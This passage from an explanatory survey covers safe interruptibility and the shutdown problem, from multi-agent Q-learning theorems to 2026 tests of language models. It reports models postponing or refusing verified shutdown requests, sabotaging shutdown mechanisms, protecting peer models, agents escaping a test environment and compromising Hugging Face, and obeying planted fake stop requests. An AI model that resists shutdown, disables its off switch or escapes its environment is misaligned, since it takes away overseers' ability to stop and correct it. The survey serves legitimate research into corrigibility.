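which depends on θ, so the second condition fails. With ε = 0.1, the chance falls from 0.05 at θ = 0 to 0.005 at θ = 0.9. These two figures and the rest of the table are calculated from the rules of the game and do not appear in the paper.

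| Action that b's Q-values favour | Chance of reward for a's action 0, θ = 0 | Same, θ = 0.9 | Chance of reward for a's action 1, θ = 0 | Same, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.905 |

Without interruptions, a should copy whatever b prefers. At θ = 0.9, action 1 is better for a in both rows, because a is learning the best response to b's interruption policy. By the same calculation, b learns to prefer 0, the action that a's interruption policy imposes, so the learned base policies don't match either. If the interruptions stopped, a would choose 1 and b would choose 0, and apart from occasional exploration neither would earn anything until they relearned the game.

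Earlier research found that independent learners in simple games like this end up playing an equilibrium, even when their Q-values don't converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that interruptions remove even this weaker guarantee.

### Discarding the interrupted steps

Their remedy is to send all agents a signal at the end of each step, before any Q-value changes, that shows whether any agent obeyed an interruption during that step. If one did, they all discard the step. Theorem 4 states that independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration are then dynamically safely interruptible. In the matching game, both agents followed their base policies in all the remaining steps, so a's chances of reward return to their values at θ = 0. Bob's car would discard the steps in which Adam brakes by hand, so tailgating would no longer look rewarding.

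Discarding data can itself bias learning. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample where this happens because whether a step stays in the data depends on whether it led to the dangerous state.

In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, the decision to interrupt depends on the current state and comes before the step's outcome. The agent would keep the step that led into the dangerous state and discard only the steps it took there while obeying the interruption. In the remaining steps where the agent took a given action in a given state, rewards and next states therefore occur in the same proportions as they would without interruptions.

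The argument depends on this timing. If Adam took over partway through a step because the car had started to skid, discarding that step would remove evidence about skidding, and the bias would return.

Discarding steps can also remove most of the data. If the scheme calls for interrupting all m agents, a step is kept only if every agent ignores the interruption, which happens with probability (1 − θ)^m. At θ = 0.9, one in 100 such steps is kept with two agents and one in 100,000 with five. One NIPS reviewer called the mechanism "overly strong" and asked what would change if the agents could share a model of the interruptions instead. Another pointed out that cars of different brands may not exchange interruption signals.

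### Exploration gets slower with every agent

In the worst case, the operators try to interrupt every agent at every step. The group then tries a neglected joint action only if all m agents ignore their interruptions and explore at the same time. Theorem 1 gives two schedules for this case. One is the 2016 paper's clock-based schedule, which works unchanged for any number of agents.

The other schedule depends on n, the number of visits to each state, and appears to contain a mistake. El Mhamdi and colleagues let ε and 1 − θ fall in proportion to 1 over the m-th root of n, where m is the number of agents. The chance that all m agents ignore their interruptions and explore is then proportional to 1/n², which falls too fast for exploration to continue forever. Using the 2m-th root gives 1/n, which falls slowly enough, and for one agent it matches Orseau and Armstrong's square root.

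With this correction and c′ = 1, a single agent still ignores 0.1% of interruptions after a million visits to a state. Each agent ignores 3% in a group of two, 25% in a group of five, and 50% in a group of ten. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect θ could rise faster in practice, because real operators would not interrupt every agent all the time.

### What the theorems leave out

Interruptions can still influence which equilibrium a group reaches, because they affect how often the agents visit each state and update each Q-value. In the matching game, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally good. If joint action learners start with all Q-values at zero and interruptions repeatedly force both agents to choose 0, the Q-value of (0, 0) rises first, and the agents may settle there. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition permits this kind of bias.

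All the theorems assume that agents store their Q-values in tables and observe the full state. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that agents using neural networks might overfit to the states that interruptions push them into. They suggest training more often on data recorded long after the last interruption, but leave this to future work. Agents with a memory pose another problem, because discarding a step from training doesn't erase it from the memory. The drones tested by Conrad and colleagues flew worse after an override partly because of memory built up during it.

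The paper contains no experiments, which one of the reviewers regretted. EPFL, the group's university, published a news release, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, in which Alexandre Maurer, one of the four researchers, says the method works "no matter how complicated the AI system is". The theorems don't support a claim that broad. El Mhamdi, more cautious in the same release, rules out using the system in fully autonomous shuttle buses without human supervision. He suggests training it in simulation first and then installing the result in a car that explores very little.

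### Adversaries, supervisors and delegated work

In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), the same group next added an adversary who corrupts what the agent perceives. In one example, operators can interrupt the agent in one state but not in another, and the adversary makes the second state look like the first. A greedy agent then takes the action that is best in the first state, but in the second state that action traps it at a heavy loss. Occasional random actions give it a chance to get back to where operators can stop it.

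Åslund and colleagues therefore let the agent keep exploring forever, so it never becomes fully optimal. Such an agent can be dynamically safely interruptible, but it can meet the 2016 definition only if what counts as optimal is changed. If every action keeps some fixed minimum probability, θ can rise as 1 − c′/n instead of 1 − c′/√n. After a million visits to a state, the agent ignores at most one interruption in a million, rather than up to one in a thousand. But permanent exploration is dangerous near a cliff, so one of their designs ranks the actions and reduces the probability of the worst ones to zero. This requires designers to know how many actions could be unsafe. Åslund and colleagues study only a single agent and leave groups for later.

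Later research on groups has also moved away from learning rules. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game, in which an agent unsure of a person's preferences decides whether to let that person overrule it. In the extended game, two agents each choose between acting alone and letting a human pick their action. The agents are uncertain which of two games they are playing and how rational the human is. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the system corrigible if the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to defer to the human.

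When neither agent's best action depends on the other's, a more rational supervisor makes both agents more willing to defer. But if the agents think they may be in a game of conflicting interests, like rock-paper-scissors, one of them can become less willing to defer as the supervisor becomes more rational. These results come from calculated equilibria, and Dable-Heath and colleagues leave open whether agents that learn would reach the corrigible equilibrium or could learn to abandon it.

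Groups of agents can also resist interruption in ways that a neutral learning rule does not address. In the experiments in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, language models acted to protect another model from shutdown without being given that goal. An agent that stops may also have already delegated work to other agents, which continue without it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers highly capable systems made up of many weaker agents, recommends tracking every delegated process so that overseers can stop those too. It also recommends procedures for restarting the work safely if the interruption proves unwarranted.

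## Does safe interruptibility solve the shutdown problem?

Safe interruptibility covers only part of the shutdown problem, which is to design a capable agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the instruction. Soares and colleagues posed this problem in 2015 as a small test case for corrigibility. They describe a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agent it builds must be corrigible too.

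"Corrigibility" (2015) sets five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. The function must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. It must give the agent a reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

These requirements are hard to meet because an agent can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to run, so it has a reason to disable the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a copy without a button. Simple programs are easy to shut down because they can't consider these options. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for resisting shutdown would help, because the agent would still have a reason to look for methods that the penalties don't cover.

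News outlets nevertheless presented the 2016 paper as a solution. Its abstract mentions an operator pressing "the big red button", and Business Insider repeated the phrase in its headline, *Google has developed a 'big red button'*. Motherboard's *Google Researchers Have Come Up With an AI Kill Switch* said a safely interruptible AI can always be shut down, "no matter what", but such an agent ignores some interruptions by design, because θ stays below 1 while it learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues call the "big red button" description misleading because anyone can install a kill switch, and the hard part is to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid its use.

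### A universal agent that does not learn to resist

Orseau and Armstrong make one claim about very powerful agents, that operators can repeatedly force a certain ideal agent to follow a worse policy without teaching it to resist. This agent learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment. Orseau and Armstrong offer it as a counterexample to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a very powerful agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its expected reward.

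AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised planner, was an obvious candidate. It assigns a probability to every computable environment and maximises expected reward, but it may explore too little to ever become optimal. Orseau and Armstrong therefore adapted Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which works from a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments. The agent follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list that fits everything it has observed so far, but occasionally acts at random instead. At step t, a burst of random actions starts with a probability of about 1/(2√t) and lasts log t steps. The first million steps therefore contain about 1,000 bursts, which take up a little over 1% of the time.

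Theorem 18 states that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense if θ rises as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). The proof first shows that the agent eventually settles on one model. An observation that contradicts a model rules it out for good, so the agent only moves down the list, and it can't move past the true environment because no observation contradicts it. The random bursts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so on average it does about as well as the optimal policy for the model it settled on.

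It remains to show that this policy is also close to optimal in the true environment. Suppose it falls noticeably short of optimal at a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. At each of those steps, some fixed-length sequence of actions would produce an observation that contradicts the model. A random burst can contain that sequence by chance if the agent obeys no interruption during it. Such bursts become rarer as θ rises but never stop, so one would eventually rule the model out. This contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it.

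No computer could run this agent, because no algorithm can search the whole list and find the optimal policies. The theorem also excludes environments with any randomness, and it guarantees good performance only on average over time.

Exploration causes a further problem. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that an agent exploring enough to become optimal in general environments must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. If some sequence permanently disables the stop button, such an agent will eventually carry it out by chance. Under the definition of safe interruptibility, which is lenient about irreversible mistakes, this isn't a failure.

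Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent leaves exploration to trusted mentors, such as human operators. It is a version of AIXI that considers very low rewards possible but has only ever received high ones, which makes it averse to anything new. It hands control to a mentor at random moments and whenever the reward it expects falls below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when acting on its own, never brings about an event that a short enough computable rule can describe unless a mentor has done so before. Disabling the button might be such an event.

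Theorem 18 only partly answers Omohundro and Bostrom, whose argument concerns agents that maximise the reward they actually expect, taking shutdown into account. Orseau and Armstrong's own two-state example supports that argument, because the agent that maximises reward given the interruptions arranges never to be interrupted. The universal agent behaves differently because it optimises for a world without interruptions. It shows that a very capable learner need not resist its operators, though one that maximises the reward it actually expects may still resist shutdown.

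The model is also built for temporary overrides. In it, a permanent shutdown would be an interruption that never ends, during which the agent would still occasionally act on its own. Operators who want the agent off would instead cut the power, which would end the learning that the theorem describes.

### An agent that foresees its shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, objected that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption. In *Interruptibility* (2017), he argued that it therefore doesn't help with an AI that foresees its shutdown before anyone has switched it off. He added that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it.

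An agent can foresee an interruption without planning around it. A safely interruptible agent comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it leaves interruptions out of its decisions, whether it remembers them or predicts them. The universal agent plans far ahead and may learn to predict when an operator will press the button. But the possible environments it considers describe only what follows from its actions, and an interruption changes the actions themselves. The agent therefore plans as if the press will not affect what it does next.

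This protection applies only if the stop works by overriding the agent's actions. If the button instead cuts the power to the agent's computer, the effects of pressing it are part of the environment, and an agent with a good model of the world can work out that a press would end its rewards. The guarantee also doesn't cover early behaviour, because the theorems describe what the agent converges to. An agent that already knew about off switches could disable one on its first day without violating the definition.

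Yudkowsky's point about code is stronger. In the 2016 model, no action can remove the interruption mechanism. If the agent could edit its own program, it would expect neither gain nor loss from deleting the mechanism itself, because it acts as if the mechanism will never operate again. A slight increase in speed would then be reason enough to delete it.

However, his summary of the method is inaccurate. He writes that after an interruption the algorithm updates as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. That resembles the compensatory rewards in Armstrong's earlier work, but the 2016 algorithms learn from the reward the agent actually receives, even during an interruption.

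### What an indifferent agent neglects

Safe interruptibility gives an agent no reason to preserve its shutdown mechanism, a weakness it shares with other utility indifference methods. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) classes interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference for agents that make a sequence of decisions. Indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction, but it doesn't give the agent any incentive to preserve equipment useful only for shutdown, to make sure it receives the correct instruction, or to avoid building agents that resist shutdown.

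Soares and colleagues had already proved a version of this. Until the button is pressed, their indifferent agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press it. If it were writing control software for construction machinery, it wouldn't do even a little extra work to make the machines halt safely on command. By their Theorem 6, it will accept an arbitrarily large loss in the event of a shutdown in exchange for any gain in its normal task, however small.

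The same reasoning applies to safe interruptibility. Suppose the warehouse robot's stop-signal receiver uses battery power that the robot could use to carry boxes. The best policy in a world without interruptions would then switch the receiver off, and by Theorem 7 that policy is safely interruptible. In the off-switch gridworld, disabling the interruption required a detour, so Q-learning did not press the button. If the shortest route to the goal had crossed the button, an agent with the same property would have disabled the interruption.

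Carey and Everitt propose a stronger property, shutdown instructability, which depends on the person as well as the agent. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Let H = 0 mean that the user asks it to shut down, and S = 0 that it has shut down, along with any agents it created. The first condition is obedience:

$$P\bigl(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)\bigr)=1.$$

The "do" means that the chatbot must shut down if someone sets the request to "shut down" from outside, even when the user would not have made that request. A chatbot that opens a new window to continue the conversation fails this condition. The second condition, vigilance, requires the user to ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect to be worse off if the chatbot continues. A chatbot that hides the harm it does can break this condition. The third, caution, requires that shutting down would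 leave the user no worse off, on average, than some neutral level. It rules out a chatbot that makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

On average, an agent that meets all three conditions benefits the user or at least does no harm. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the user asks it to stop and it does, so the result is at least as good as always shutting down, which caution already makes acceptable. Safe interruptibility provides only something close to obedience, since θ approaches 1, and has no counterpart to the other two conditions. Shutdown instructability also has gaps. Carey and Everitt note that it would allow an agent to cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

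In the off-switch game, the agent is unsure what the person wants and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad, which gives it a reason to obey. A safely interruptible agent, by contrast, should not let interruptions change its goals. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows with several examples that the off-switch agent can lose its reason to obey if the programmers make a mistake in its model of possible human preferences.

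### Giving obedience priority over the task

A more recent proposal, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), makes obedience a separate goal that outranks the task. Nayebi first proves that, for an agent that maximises a single discounted sum of rewards, no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across every environment with three features. In these environments, shutting down earns the agent 0 from then on, the agent can tamper with its reward, permanently replacing it with more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophic states carry positive rewards.

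Safe interruptibility avoids part of this difficulty, because the agent doesn't choose its interruptions and needn't find them rewarding. It doesn't protect against tampering, which can earn the agent just as much reward in the task without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong set that problem aside by assuming a correct reward function.

Nayebi replaces the single reward with five scores in strict order of priority. The first rewards waiting for a human decision over acting alone or switching oneself off. The next three reward keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, and avoiding irreversible effects, in that order. The last rewards ordinary task performance, and its weight is too small to outweigh the others. In a one-round game, the best policy under these scores always waits for the human, leaves the switch intact and tells the truth. Nayebi extends the result to agents that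 act over many steps and create other agents. If the agent learns its scores with small errors, the probability of a violation stays below a limit that can be calculated.

That makes the accuracy of the learned scores crucial. Nayebi regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting data that cover enough situations. It may be harder, because an agent optimising a learned score for truthfulness can exploit the score's mistakes, much as Soares and colleagues feared with penalties. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility.

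### Stop requests to language models

Researchers can now measure what capable agents do when told to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of software work partway through and inserted a shutdown request. They tested seven language models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three datasets, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

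The models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, and least often on SWE-bench Verified, in 0.8%. The rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, which consists of real conversations with developers. Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of these failures. On SWE-chat, 61% of failures came after the check had confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

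Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they planted a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
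| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the check, models that readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones. Orseau and Armstrong's model avoids this problem because the designers specify in advance which signals count. Orseau and Armstrong suggest a digitally signed message as one example.

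These tests measure compliance with a request that has already arrived, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. Other experiments have given models the chance to interfere with shutdown. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials with 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Perez cautions that such set-ups are artificial and don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

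The 2016 theorems don't transfer directly to these models. They concern what an agent learns from repeated interruptions, whereas a language model can learn about shutdown from its training text before anyone interrupts it. In these tests, a single request could produce a refusal without further training. Developers also often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which Theorem 14 doesn't cover, and the models rarely observe the full state of the systems they work on. Interruptions could still bias later training. A coding agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions, much as Sarsa does, if its developers score every interrupted attempt as a failure.

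Because neither instructions nor training reliably make a model stop, Perez argues that stopping it must depend on controls the agent cannot alter or get around. A language model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions. Operators can halt this program by revoking its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. Engineering guidance for AI agents now also recommends placing shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning and adding ways to reverse what it has already done. But only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez examined contain binding requirements about stopping.

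Such controls don't remove an agent's reasons for getting around them, and they may not stop everything the agent has started. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.
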